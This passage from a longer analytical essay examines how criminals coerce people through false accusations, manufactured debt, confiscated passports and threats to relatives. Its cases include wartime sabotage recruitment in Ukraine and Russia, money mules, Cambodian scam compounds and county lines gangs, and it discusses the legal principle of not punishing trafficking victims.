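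Some targets haven't even sent anyone a location. SSU (2026) warns that Russian operatives posing as Ukrainian officers threaten people with prosecution on invented grounds, such as buying medicine from Russian websites, and may send them a forged summons. The operatives also take personal data from online shops' customer databases, which presumably makes them more convincing. They then offer to have the case dropped in return for money or a task, which can range from moving a parcel to preparing a terrorist attack. The SSU and the police uncovered dozens of these attempts in 2026.

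The method seems to have come from ordinary fraud. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) reports that Ukrainian police are investigating 449 fraud cases in which callers posed as SSU officers and accused people of offences such as financing Russia. Recruiters now use the method too. It suits a country at war, because helping the enemy is a grave crime and few people know exactly what counts as help. Gambetta and Przepiorka observed that real secrets are most useful where there are more rules than the state can enforce. False accusations probably work best where people don't fully understand the rules.

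### The boy who tried to stop

A case from Odesa looks more like ordinary blackmail. The SSU reports that a 14-year-old student looking for easy money on Telegram burned a soldier's car. When he wasn't paid, he tried to break off contact. His Russian handlers then threatened to leak compromising material about him unless he carried out another task.

The boy knew he was burning a car, so this was not retroactive complicity in the strict sense. He had chosen the first crime, and the threat was about whether he could stop. The SSU does not say what the material was. If it was proof of the arson, the handlers had a real hold over him that he had never meant to give them.

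The pay-and-replacement account doesn't easily explain this case, because the handlers tried to keep a recruit who wanted to leave. But sending a threat takes almost no effort, and they may have been looking for a replacement as well. The SSU doesn't report that he did the second task, so the case is evidence that handlers use such threats, but not that the threats work.

The threat may have been weaker than it looked. SSU's *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'* (2026) reports that the agency recorded more than 300 acts of Russian sabotage and terrorism in 2026, and that it and the police solved 249 of them, or about four in five. If the boy faced similar odds, the police would probably have found him without help from his handlers, and a denunciation could have raised his chance of punishment by only about 20 percentage points. A 14-year-old is unlikely to reason like this,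 and he may also have been more afraid of what his parents would find out.

Continuing can also be more dangerous than recruits realise. *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes a bomb that killed a 15-year-old and badly injured a 17-year-old near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2025. They were carrying it for handlers they had met on Telegram, who detonated it remotely. Recruits who weigh the risks of reporting against those of one more task will probably not consider that their handlers might kill them.

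### Paid, tricked or both?

On the day that the SSU described how a fake officer had coerced the 17-year-old in Boryspil, regional prosecutors gave a different account of what appears to be the same case. According to InternetUA's *У Борисполі 17-річного юнака підозрюють у підпалі трьох причепів* (2026), they said that a stranger on Telegram suggested he burn some trailers and he agreed. They did not mention a girl, an accusation or a threat, and were still checking whether Russia was involved.

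Both versions could be true, since someone can agree to a task because of a threat. Prosecutors don't need to prove blackmail to convict him of arson, so they may have left it out. But a researcher who had only the prosecutors' statement would count him as a willing recruit, and one who had only the SSU's would count him as a victim.

The best count available comes from Russia. *Teenage saboteurs* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, found that Russia had detained at least 240 minors over sabotage and terrorist attacks since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Officials attributed 205 of the cases to a desire for money. Six teenagers had acted under the influence of scammers, and five said they opposed the war. The motives of the other 24 are unclear, but even if somebody had threatened or tricked all of them, they and the six would make up only one in eight of the total.

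The count covers why officials think the teenagers started, but not why they continued, so it would list the Odesa boy as someone who wanted money and omit the blackmail. Mediazona also describes groups held together by threats. Investigators allege that two men, aged 36 and 20, forced three minors to burn railway equipment near Moscow by threatening them with legal trouble, and kept all the client's money.

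The officials' view of motives may not be reliable either. Memorial's *Politically motivated prosecution of minors in Russia* (2026) explains that the human rights group most often learns of children's cases from press releases by the FSB, Russia's security service, and that investigators often pressure minors. The FSB has since given a rather different picture. In October 2026 it announced that since July 2025 it had detained 56 people aged 12 to 24 who had committed crimes under psychological pressure after using a dating chatbot, according to the state outlet Vesti.ru's *ФСБ раскрыла схему вербовки россиян через сервис знакомств "Дайвинчик"*. Eight of the ten detained most recently were minors. If the proportion was similar among the others, about 45 of the 56 were under 18, far more than Mediazona's six. Some of these arrests came after Mediazona's count, and some of the detainees were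 couriers for fraudsters, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Teenagers paid to commit arson can also be misled about it. Mediazona found that clients usually pass the arson off as insurance fraud or some other shady business, and never mention that the law treats it as terrorism or sabotage. Unlike the student in Ternopil, who thought an innocent act was a serious crime, these teenagers think a serious crime is a minor one. If a client later tells them that they could spend years in prison, he is telling the truth, so they can't escape his hold by checking the facts.

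The punishments are heavy enough to frighten them. Memorial describes two St Petersburg schoolboys, both 14 when police arrested them, who threw a bottle of flammable liquid at a railway relay cabinet. The damage came to 758 roubles (less than $10), and the cabinet needed only some repainting. A court convicted both boys of terrorism and sentenced one to four years and the other to two. The boy with the longer sentence said that an adult he knew only by an online nickname had manipulated and threatened him.

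### Who benefits from each version

The Ukrainian and Russian stories are almost the same, with the countries reversed. In the FSB's version, Ukrainian agents pose first as potential girlfriends or boyfriends, and then as FSB officers who accuse the target of helping the Ukrainian army. Each government publicises the method when the enemy uses it and admits nothing about its own recruiters. Both governments may use it, or criminals may have invented it and sold the results to both.

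Each side also has reasons to prefer some explanations to others. The SSU wants people to report suspicious approaches, and stories about tricked teenagers make good warnings. These stories also suggest that few Ukrainians help Russia willingly. Russian officials can present teenagers who were paid or tricked as proof that Ukraine buys or preys on children, which is less awkward for them than a teenager who opposes the war. However, Mediazona notes that Russian investigators also look for political motives and treason, which let them bring more serious charges.

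Some of the supposed recruiters may have worked for the FSB. Its Sverdlovsk branch admitted to a "social experiment" in which it took three hours to find ten people willing to do any job for money, including sabotage, and handed them over to the police. But Ukrainian military intelligence has published videos of fires that Russian minors started, so the FSB did not invent Ukraine's involvement. Defendants in both countries also have a reason to say they were threatened, because someone who acted under threat can expect more sympathy than someone who acted for money.

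Officials' statements that don't suit their own campaigns therefore carry some weight. Olena Semikina, an adviser to the head of the SSU, said in 2025 that the motives for sabotage were mainly financial. According to the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, an SSU spokesman told Radio Liberty that 55% of exposed recruits were unemployed and 22% were minors. LB.ua's *Я знав що це допомога росіянам. Шкодую. Це дурість* (2026) takes its title from a teenage saboteur's admission that he knew he was helping the Russians and that it was stupid.

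In Eurochild's *How Russian Intelligence uses children for crimes in Ukraine*, however, volunteers from a Ukrainian charity write that most of the children acted under direct pressure or without fully understanding what they were doing, and should be treated primarily as victims. They give several examples but no count. Their claim and Semikina's could both be true, since a 14-year-old can want the money and have little idea what he has agreed to.

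On this evidence, most young saboteurs in both countries probably start for the money. Recruitment by false accusation looks less common, though both security services report it as a growing or recurring problem. Nobody has published figures on how many paid recruits later face threats.

### Money mules

Far more people find out afterwards that they have helped launder money. A money mule is someone whose account or identity criminals use to move their proceeds, whether or not that person knows it. Cifas, which runs the database where banks and other companies record suspected fraud, reported more than 13,000 British cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). People under 30 accounted for 57% of them.

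The increase is less alarming than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) attributes part of it to better detection and to a new category for mule cases, introduced in 2025. Cifas recorded over 22,000 cases linked to that category in 2025. If the two sets of figures count the same thing, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and 14,000 in the second. The total for early 2026 would then be no higher than in the previous six months.

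In 2023, authorities from 26 countries working with Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 10,759 money mules but only 474 recruiters, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The US Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* reports action against about 4,750 suspected mules during a ten-week campaign in 2021. These figures depend heavily on how hard the authorities looked, and they don't show what the mules knew.

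*Lived experiences of money muling*, a study for the British Home Office by Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026), classifies money mules on a scale taken from the FBI. Complicit mules know they are moving criminal money, witting mules suspect it or ignore obvious signs, and unwitting mules have no idea. There is no reliable estimate of how many belong to each group. All nine mules interviewed were unwitting, but the researchers found them among 159 initial contacts and had ruled out anyone who was facing prosecution or still moving money. Complicit mules also had little reason to volunteer, since the only reward was a £30 donation to charity.

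A poll of 2,233 British adults makes it more plausible that many money mules are unwitting. Respondents were told about three people who let others move money through their accounts. Only 18% of respondents, and 12% of those aged 16 to 24, recognised that all three arrangements were illegal. In one of them, a woman gave an organisation access to her account in return for £5,000 and commission. 36% thought this was legal, almost as many as thought it was illegal.

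### Threats after the first transfer

Jeffreson and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical situations. About 37 of them (18%) reported having moved money in the previous five years "because someone made you". Only 99 reported having acted as mules. If all 37 were among them, nearly four in ten of these mules had felt forced at some point.

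The sample wasn't representative, so this can't be generalised to other mules. The question also covered anything from a death threat to a nagging boyfriend, and respondents weren't asked whether the pressure began before or after the first transfer. Professionals who work with mules did describe recruiters who moved from persuasion to threats when somebody hesitated. The FBI also warns in *Money Mules* that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if the mules stop.

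But many recruiters don't seem to want a lasting hold. About a third of the transfers or other mule activities in the British survey happened only once. Some interviewees made the number of transfers they had agreed to and never heard from the recruiter again. A recruiter may lose interest once the bank has noticed an account, because a frightened mule is then of little further use. However, one support organisation reported that criminals then forced mules into other work, such as selling drugs.

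The people applying the pressure also differ from the fake officers in Ukraine. Coercion typically came from someone the mule already knew, and a friend, partner or relative had made the request in 80% of the activities. An abusive partner can harm a woman directly and does not need to invent a criminal charge, but he may still depend on her false beliefs. One interviewee's partner had secretly blocked other people from contacting her, and she thought that they had blocked her. This left her with nobody to question what he told her about moving money.

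### When does a mule become guilty?

Someone who honestly believed that she was helping a friend with a banking problem would not normally be guilty of money laundering in the US or Britain, although the FBI warns that mules can face prison, fines or community service "even if unwitting". The main US money-laundering statute applies to people who know that the money comes from some kind of crime, even if they don't know which kind. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also covers people who only suspect it.

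The recruiter's threat can change that. Suppose he tells her after the first transfer that the money was stolen and that she is now a criminal. She probably isn't, because she didn't know. But now she knows, or at least suspects, so if she gives in and makes a second transfer, she may commit the offence he accused her of.

It can be hard for a money mule to find out whether she will be treated as a victim or an offender. Jeffreson and colleagues found that support organisations tended to see mules as victims, while police and banks paid more attention to what the mules had known and how vulnerable they were. One police interviewee said of an unwitting mule, "Technically you’re an offender, but you’re also a victim as well."

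A mule can also suffer without being guilty of anything. Banks may close her account and add a fraud marker to her record, which can make it harder to find work or somewhere to live. So even if a mule who is afraid to go to her bank is wrong to fear prison, she may be right to fear losing her account. The recruiter therefore has a stronger hold over her than the fake policeman had over the student, since part of what she fears could happen.

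### Warnings that help and warnings that frighten

A public warning can free someone trapped by a false accusation if it corrects the belief that keeps him trapped. The SSU tells people that it never sends official documents through messaging apps and never gives members of the public dubious tasks. The warning is useful because a target can apply it without knowing any law. Even if he isn't sure whether sending a location was a crime, he can tell that a caller who asks him to burn a van isn't a real officer.

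Warnings about punishment are riskier. Semikina said that anyone who agrees to carry out an enemy plan has committed treason and could get up to 15 years or a life sentence. In Russia, stencilled notices on relay cabinets warn that sabotage can also bring a life sentence. These messages may well deter a teenager who has not yet replied to an advertisement, but they also confirm what the blackmailer has told a teenager who has already burned something.

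Publicising how many cases the police solve may be safer than publicising the maximum sentence. It should deter newcomers just as well, and existing recruits have less reason to fear a blackmailer if they expect the police to find them anyway. The SSU's figure of 249 solved cases might therefore be more useful in a warning.

No one knows whether any of these warnings reduce recruitment. Russian police still arrest teenagers for arson every month, but there might have been more arrests without the warnings.

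### The reporting chatbot

Ukrainians who are approached can report it to the SSU by phone, by email or through a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man". The chatbot had received over 5,000 reports by the time of a conference in Kyiv in 2025. Semikina, quoted in Euromaidan Press, said that the authorities had detained more than 600 people in a year and a half. The article's subheading credits the chatbot with helping them do this, but she didn't say how many of the arrests began with a report to it.

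The 5,000 reports don't measure how many recruits the chatbot has saved either. Several people may report the same advertisement, and many of them would never have accepted the offer. More reports could also mean that recruiters are contacting more people.

Ukrainian police have also said that 260 children contacted the authorities themselves after recruiters approached them, and that their reports helped to prevent attacks. According to the Eurochild article, more than 700 people were detained between spring 2024 and the end of 2025, and about a quarter of them, roughly 175, were minors. The periods may not match, but at least as many children seem to have reported an approach as were caught. It would help to know how many of the 260 had already done something for the recruiter, because he might have had a hold over them.

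A person who thinks he is already working for the SSU won't think of using the chatbot to report his handler unless he has seen the warning about fake officers. The SSU also sensibly advises people to report before they commit a crime, but this offers little to someone like the Odesa boy, who wanted to stop after the first fire. He needed to know how the authorities would treat him if he came forward, which depends on the legal exemptions for people who report.

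### Going to the bank

For money mules, the equivalent of the chatbot is often the bank. The FBI advises anyone who suspects they are a mule to stop communicating with the criminal, stop transferring money, and keep their receipts and messages. A mule who also tells the bank at once may help it stop the money before it moves on. She also has a better claim to have acted innocently than someone who made five more transfers first.

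The British interviews suggest that mules often need to talk to somebody else before they seek formal help. For those who pulled out, talking to a trusted friend or relative was a crucial step because it confirmed their suspicions and gave them the confidence to look for that help. This fits the idea that wrong beliefs keep people from leaving. It also helps explain why recruiters stay in frequent contact, which leaves a mule little time to think or ask anyone else.

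Participants in the study wanted anonymous helplines where mules could get advice without risking their accounts. Police officers favoured "cease and desist" notices, which they considered effective for people with limited involvement. Jeffreson and colleagues didn't test either idea. A bank can't promise to keep every account open, because some people who claim to be unwitting will be lying. But if mules expect to lose their accounts for coming forward, many will wait for the bank to find out, and some will make more transfers in the meantime.

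## Do debt, confiscated documents and collateral hold coerced workers?

Recruiters may persuade a worker that he owes money even when they can't persuade him that he is guilty of a crime. In 2024, traffickers delivered Hongxi, a 19-year-old from China, to a compound in Bavet, a Cambodian border town, where he had to defraud strangers online. On arrival, he learned that he owed the manager $4,500, the price the compound had paid for him. Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) includes his account and draws on interviews with 58 survivors of such compounds.

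Hongxi had borrowed nothing, and no court would have made him pay. His debt was manufactured, which means the creditor invents or inflates it to claim the debtor's work. The creditor also decides what the work is worth, how much to charge for a bed, and which mistakes to fine.

### Why work doesn't clear the debt

Suppose a compound credits a worker who owes $4,500 with wages of $800 a month. It charges him $300 a month for food and a bed, plus 5% monthly interest, which comes to $225 in the first month. He would pay off the debt in about 13 months. But if the managers also fine him $400 a month for missing targets, his first month's charges come to $925, and he ends the month owing $4,625. After a year he owes about $6,490. Any fines above $275 a month would make the debt grow, so the managers can keep him in debt by continuing to fine him.

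The figures are invented, but real compounds use the same kinds of charges. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *A Wicked Problem* (2026), based mainly on interviews with 19 survivors, found that workers first saw a written contract once they were inside. Missing a monthly quota added to their debt, and managers also penalised workers for yawning or talking. Most of the 19 received some wages, but none received everything they had been promised. At least 50 of Amnesty's 58 interviewees were never paid.

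One man from Bangladesh had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 in profit for the company, or about $11,000 a month. At that rate, a worker would earn back Hongxi's purchase price in less than two weeks, so a debt of that size can last only if the compound counts very little of what he brings in toward it.

An ordinary borrower with an abusive lender might go to court, declare bankruptcy or borrow elsewhere on better terms. A worker in a compound can do none of these. But the compound can't sue him either, and a recorded debt alone doesn't stop him from walking out, so leaving must carry some other penalty.

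### Passports and the price of release

OHCHR cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers in the compounds. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* cites a finding by UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, that they come from at least 80 countries and territories. The compounds had taken the passports of most survivors OHCHR interviewed, often on the pretext of arranging a visa. This affected people from outside the region most, because they couldn't cross a border or stay legally without a passport.

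Managers demanded money for workers' release. One survivor paid more than $3,000 to settle a "bill" for his recruitment and living costs, and another was asked for $4,500. Families faced ransom demands of $30,000 and reportedly as much as $100,000. A Taiwanese man told Amnesty International that his managers had offered him a choice between paying $30,000 and working for at least two years. These amounts vary too much to reflect actual expenses, and probably depend more on what the managers think a family can raise.

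A debt is useful to a boss even when the compound's gates are locked, because it gives families a sum to pay and the worker some hope. Many of Amnesty's interviewees carried out scams partly because they thought it would buy their freedom. As in the earlier example of repeated demands, a boss gains by making the end seem near.

OHCHR heard from people whose managers wouldn't let them leave even after they had completed the agreed contract, and Amnesty found that some debts grew the longer a person worked. Workers who notice this have no reason to work harder to pay off the debt. Managers then have to make them work some other way, and survivors describe beatings and electric shocks for missing targets.

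### What happened when the guards left

Cambodia began a national crackdown on the compounds in July 2025. In a few places it removed the guards but left everything else as it was, which helps show whether debt alone could hold workers. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) draws on interviews with 73 people held in compounds during this period. Eight of them left two compounds as the guards were fleeing the police. One of the eight, a man from Sierra Leone whom Amnesty calls Alpha, said that the managers and guards burned everything and ran, so he and his friends ran too. The guards' departure hadn't cancelled anyone's debt or, presumably, returned anyone's passport.

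Others escaped while the guards were still there. Two Thai captives had heard about the crackdown and waited for it to reach them. When it didn't, they broke out in a group of 17 after someone hit a guard with a brick and a glass bottle. The guards caught three of the group. Hassan, a Moroccan man, got out of a compound in the border town of Poipet by abandoning his passport and everything else he had there.

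This suggests that guards, walls and the fear of torture were the main things keeping people in. All 73 had suffered or witnessed torture or other ill-treatment, usually after somebody tried to escape. UN Geneva (2026), summarising the OHCHR report, similarly describes control as the defining feature of these operations, whether they occupy a walled town or a single apartment.

Amnesty mostly met people who had left, so it probably would not have met a worker who, believing he still owed money, stayed at his desk after the guards ran. The Cambodian government says that 241,888 people left the country voluntarily between mid-January and 19 April 2026, but it doesn't say how many had been captives, so the figure can't fill this gap.

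Some managers moved their captives to other compounds at night to avoid raids, while others let them go. One group drove several captives to the edge of Poipet and left them there, telling them that the police would soon collect them. Managers who had put a price on every captive gave up that money once holding captives became dangerous. The replacement account would predict this, and OHCHR reports that compounds quickly find new workers after a raid.

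### Stranded without papers

Losing a passport mattered more to workers after they got out of the scam compounds. Cambodia fines foreigners $10 a day for overstaying a visa, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026). Someone held for 11 months would owe about $3,300, roughly what the compounds charged people to leave. The compound may well have caused the overstay by keeping the passport, but the government collects the fine, and some survivors had to borrow the money.

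This trapped some nationalities more than others. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Indonesians and Filipinos could get help from their embassies in Cambodia. A volunteer rescuer had a list of 223 people still asking for help to get home, most of them from Uganda and Kenya. The only shelter that took in people from the compounds had turned away more than 300. The rescuer said that some had gone back to work in the compounds because they would otherwise have slept on the street. No guard was forcing them to return, and hunger explains their decision better than any debt to the managers.

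Some debts remained after workers escaped. Many people had borrowed from relatives, neighbours or moneylenders to pay for the journey or the ransom, and OHCHR found that creditors threatened those who came home unable to repay. About 70% of the survivors in its small survey wanted to migrate again. A real debt to a lender at home may therefore do more to send someone back into danger than the invented debt meant to keep him in the compound.

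### Collateral given and property taken

A worker's passport in a manager's safe resembles the kind of hostage Williamson recommended, since it is worth a great deal to the worker and little to anyone else. But the manager has a reason to keep it, because it helps him stop the worker from leaving.

Williamson's buyer can get his bond back by honouring the order, but an employer who confiscates a worker's passport keeps it however well the worker performs. In the earlier formula, w, the chance that a loyal partner loses the hostage, is then almost as high as h, the chance that a cheat does. Holding the passport therefore gives the worker almost no incentive to do the job and mainly makes it harder for him to leave.

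The cocaine suppliers who sent relatives to Europe chose what to offer, knew what would forfeit it, and got something in return. Most compound workers handed over their passports because of a lie about visas. The more useful questions are whether a person can get his property back on known terms by doing what he agreed to do, and whether the holder can make those terms harsher afterwards. Asking whether he handed it over willingly is not enough, because he could do so and still be deceived about when he will get it back.

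A person who joins willingly can also later be held captive. Two of the 58 people in Amnesty's 2025 report knew they were going to work in scams. One of them, Daniel, had already been freed from a compound and went back because he couldn't find work at home. At first he earned money and could leave when he liked. After some months his boss sold him to another compound, where he was locked in. Under the UN definition of trafficking, his original consent doesn't matter, because his captors used threats and confinement to exploit him.

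### County lines

British drug gangs control workers without locking them up. In a "county lines" operation, a gang in a large city takes phone orders from customers in smaller towns and sends young people, many of them under 18, to deliver the drugs. Some stay for days in the home of a vulnerable local person, but many still live with their families and go to school. Nobody guards them for most of the week, so debt matters more in keeping them working than it does in Cambodia.

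The gang typically gives a boy drugs to sell and holds him responsible for their value. If a robber takes them or the police seize them, he has to work off the loss. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, calls this debt bondage in its guidance on county lines. Police and children's charities have warned that the gang sometimes arranges the robbery itself.

Suppose a boy earns £50 a day and is carrying drugs worth £500. If strangers rob him, the gang loses £500 and he owes the gang ten days' work. If the robbers are friends of the gang, the gang gets the drugs back and he still owes the ten days. A successful staged robbery looks real, so the boy can't tell the difference and nobody has a reliable count of how many are staged.

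Making a courier answerable for every loss has an honest purpose: to stop him from selling the drugs himself and claiming they were stolen. The same rule would also suit the robber who leaves the loot with a guard overnight. But it gives the person who is owed the goods a reason to steal them, and a boy of 15 can't realistically ask for an investigation.

The debt may bind him partly because he thinks it is fair, since he agreed to look after the drugs and lost them. If the gang staged the robbery, he is acting on a false belief, like the student in Ternopil, and an adult might weaken that belief by explaining the trick. But the gang also knows where he lives and can hurt him or threaten his family, so he may keep working after he stops believing in the debt.

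If the boy's parents pay his debt, the gang that set the amount can demand more, and it now knows the family has money. If the police seize the drugs, he owes the gang for them and also faces a criminal case, which gives him two reasons not to talk to the police.

### Not punishing victims

The non-punishment principle is meant to remove the second of those reasons. It holds that authorities should not detain, charge or prosecute trafficking victims for offences they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. The UN human rights office set it out in guidelines in 2002, and South-East Asian countries included it in their 2015 convention against trafficking. In June 2025 those countries' regional bodies issued a guideline that applies it to serious crimes, including online scams. The principle goes further than the traditional defence of duress, which in English law requires a threat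 of death or serious injury, because traffickers can also control people by deceiving them or exploiting their poverty.

According to the UN guidance that Amnesty cites, the protection should not depend on whether the victim helps the police. It differs from leniency, which an offender earns by giving evidence. A worker too frightened of his former boss to testify committed the same crimes under the same pressure as one who agrees to testify.

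Hongxi's manager exploited the lack of such protection. He threatened to send police in China photographs of Hongxi running scams if Hongxi tried to escape or contact the police. The compound had forced him to commit these crimes and then used the evidence against him. Managers told two younger boys, aged 14 and 16, that the police would arrest them too.

Suppose Hongxi counts a prison sentence as a loss of 100 and thinks the photographs would raise his chance of getting one by 50 percentage points. The threat carries an expected loss of 50. If he were confident that the police would recognise nine out of ten forced workers as victims and let them go, the expected loss would be only 5. A law protecting such workers would give him that confidence only if he had heard of it and believed the police would follow it.

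Workers in the compounds have good reasons to doubt that officials will treat them as victims. None of the 73 people in Amnesty International's 2026 report had official recognition as a victim, although Cambodia's guidelines tell officials to presume that possible victims are victims until they have investigated. Most had not yet been interviewed by any state authority, so the figure reflects a lack of screening more than rejected claims. Cambodia's information minister has replied that officials screen everyone and give victims shelter and medical care. Organisations working with survivors told Amnesty that no such screening was taking place, and a single shelter with room for about 100 people could not have housed many victims.

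Some police confirmed what the managers had been saying. When Hassan asked for help in Poipet, an officer fetched his passport from the compound, then took his watch and remaining money as payment. Police in the same town arrested four Thai captives and told them to pay or face charges as illegal immigrants, but suggested they could instead ask their "employer" to collect them. Two of the women said they would rather go to jail.

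Going home isn't always safe either. Thailand has recognised some foreign survivors as victims and lifted their immigration penalties, but it also prosecutes its own citizens when they return. Thai organisations told OHCHR that they had helped about 34 victims detained on criminal charges, some for years. A court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them in July 2025. One Thai woman faced charges over bank accounts that the compound had used to move money. Her position was much like that of the British money mules, except that she had been a prisoner at the time.

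ICAT (2026), a group of UN and other international agencies that work on trafficking, argues that punishing victims discourages them from reporting and lets criminal networks carry on. Amnesty found survivors who avoided all contact with officials, took dangerous routes across borders or returned to compounds in search of another way out. These accounts make the argument plausible, but we can't tell from them how many more people would report if they felt safe. Estimating that would require comparing reports before and after a country started to apply the principle of not punishing victims.

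### How British law draws the line

England and Wales have a version of the principle in section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015. An adult has a defence if someone compelled him to commit the offence, the compulsion resulted from slavery or exploitation, and a reasonable person in his situation would have had no realistic alternative. A child doesn't have to show compulsion, only that the offence was a direct consequence of the exploitation and that a reasonable person of the same age in the same situation would have done the same. In 2018 the Court of Appeal ruled that once a defendant has produced some evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

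The county lines boy can therefore use the defence against a charge of supplying drugs, but not against charges of murder, robbery or many other serious offences. The UN's expert on trafficking thinks the gravity of the offence shouldn't matter. This disagreement affects people such as the Bangladeshi survivor who told OHCHR that his managers had ordered him to beat other workers. He acted under the same threats as someone forced to send fraudulent messages, but the people he hit were captives as well. Even if a person like him has no complete defence, prosecutors can decide not to charge him, and judges can take the threats into account.

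A defence at trial also comes late, because a boy who spends a year awaiting trial has already suffered much of what the gang told him to expect. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK over two Vietnamese boys who had pleaded guilty after police found them in cannabis factories. The court held that when there are credible signs of trafficking, a qualified person should assess the suspect before prosecutors decide whether to charge. It did not rule out all prosecutions of trafficking victims.

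### What about false claims?

Some willing criminals will certainly claim that someone forced them, because a scammer who earned good money has as much to gain from this defence as a captive does. How much this matters depends on how many of the people who claim to be victims really were coerced.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a screening process clears 90% of forced workers and wrongly clears 25% of willing ones. If 80 of every 100 people leaving a compound were forced, it clears 72 of them and five willing workers who lied. Prosecuting everyone to catch those five would punish 72 more victims. If only 20 of the 100 were forced, it clears 18 victims and 20 liars, and the objection to screening is much stronger.

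OHCHR says that the compounds deceived most of their workers about the job or the conditions. Over three years, Amnesty interviewed 133 people and judged that all but two met the definition of trafficking victims. The real proportion of victims is probably lower, since people who worked willingly and were paid have little reason to talk to a human rights group. Even so, the evidence for the Cambodian compounds looks closer to the first example than the second. The proportion could be quite different among adult drug dealers in Britain, so a good record in one setting doesn't justify the same presumption everywhere.

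Investigators can also check a worker's account. Amnesty's researchers showed survivors photographs of buildings, compared their descriptions of guard posts with satellite images and site visits, and asked how wide the river was where they had crossed the border. These checks can establish that someone was in a compound, but a willing worker could pass them too. Messages begging for rescue, a ransom payment from the family or scars from an electric baton are better evidence of captivity, while regular wage transfers to a personal account suggest that the person worked willingly.

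Another concern with county lines is that gangs will recruit more children if children are less likely to go to prison. A gang may well tell a boy that the law can't touch him. But if that is true, he can also report the gang to the police without being punished for the drugs he sold, so the gang can no longer keep him quiet by threatening to report him. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether he has somewhere safe to go afterwards, because a gang that knows his address can still hurt him.

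## How much do threats against relatives explain?

Criminals use relatives as leverage in three ways, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them hostage-taking. Partners may exchange people as guarantees for a deal. A recruiter may threaten to kill a courier's wife or child unless he carries a package. Or a group may, without seizing anyone, let an imprisoned member know that it can find his family.

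American criminal law defines hostage-taking more narrowly. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *17.7 Hostage Taking (18 U.S.C. § 1203(a))*, a hostage-taker holds someone against their will, by restraint, fear or deception, and threatens to kill, injure or keep holding them in order to make somebody else do something. A cousin who willingly flies to Colombia as a guarantee doesn't meet this definition until his hosts stop him from going home. A child still living with her parents doesn't meet it either, although a threat to kill her may control her father just as effectively.

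### People sent as guarantees

The main evidence for agreed exchanges is Giacomo Lauro's testimony about the Colombian suppliers and their Calabrian buyers, which Gambetta and Przepiorka quote from a later work. Lauro had little to gain by inventing this, but he is only one witness, and he was describing something the Colombians "used to" do.

Holding hostages suits long-distance trade, in which denunciation may be no threat and each side is at risk of being cheated at a different time. Calabrian buyers who pay in advance need to hold a Colombian in Calabria until the cocaine arrives, while Colombian suppliers who sell on credit need to hold a Calabrian in Colombia until they are paid. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that the hold can end early if somebody rescues the hostages.

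It can be hard to tell a hostage from a business representative. OCCRP's *Italy*, a news report on the arrest of 54 people in a drug case, describes an urgent meeting between two Calabrian clan bosses and a Colombian plantation owner's representative, the day after police intercepted a test shipment. Such a representative can reassure the owner that nobody stole the cocaine, but he is also someone the clans can hurt if the owner cheats them. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, describes Calabrian clans that guarantee payments, and fugitives who maintain relations with suppliers and negotiate shipments. Lasting relationships like these may have made exchanges of people less necessary.

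Trial evidence of an agreed exchange is harder to find than evidence of relatives seized after a deal went wrong. In *U.S. v. Rocha*, an American appeal, a dealer called Padilla supplied 30 kilos of cocaine on credit to Tony Rodriguez in Michigan in November 1988. Rodriguez couldn't sell it for enough to cover his debt, and disappeared. Padilla repeatedly phoned and visited Rodriguez's sister, and once threatened to hold her. Her 17-year-old son, Michael Baker, was eventually kidnapped.

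Rodriguez had not offered his nephew as a guarantee. If he had, the boy might have been in just as much danger, because Rodriguez seems to have defaulted over a bad price, not a plan to cheat. Pledging a relative is therefore risky even for someone who intends to honor the deal, since the market may cause him to default.

Court records probably understate how often partners exchange people, since nobody calls the police about an exchange that works.

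### Threats to couriers' families

The criminologist Jennifer Fleetwood spent 15 months visiting men's and women's prisons in Quito, Ecuador, to find out why people become drug mules, who carry other people's drugs across borders. *Drug mules in the international cocaine trade* (Fleetwood, 2010) reports on interviews with more than 30 traffickers, 23 of whom (14 women and 9 men) had worked as mules. Traffickers had recruited two of the 23, or about 9%, by threatening them.

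Both threats involved relatives, and both came from people the mules already knew. Marina's former partner kidnapped their daughter and told Marina she would never see the girl alive unless she brought him cocaine from Ecuador. She went to social services, but they could do little because he was the girl's legal guardian. Howard had turned down several offers, each for more money than the last. Then his wife started getting threatening phone calls, and when the drugs arrived, his contact had a pistol in his waistband.

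The contact never put the threat to Howard into words. Howard believed it partly because he had toured Colombia with bands decades earlier and had seen armed men at a cartel's headquarters. He and his wife considered going to the police but were too afraid of what the traffickers might do.

Pressure to repay a debt was more common. Graham's brother had sold a package of cocaine and spent the money. The supplier wanted the brother to work off the debt as a mule, but Graham went instead because he feared his brother would be killed and leave behind a young son. Graham could have paid the debt by selling his possessions, but the trip let him keep his standard of living and earn a little extra. If his case counts as a threat to a relative, the total rises to three in 23, or 13%, but the debt and the money also motivated him.

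Most of the mules worked at least partly for pay. Frank, who was ill and living on benefits, accepted an offer of $10,000 a kilo because he wanted to redecorate his flat, among other things. Amanda used a $2,000 advance to pay some of her debts when she and her mother were both about to lose their homes. Several women said they did it mainly to provide for their families. Relatives therefore influenced many of these decisions, but more often because the mules wanted to support them than because a trafficker might kill them.

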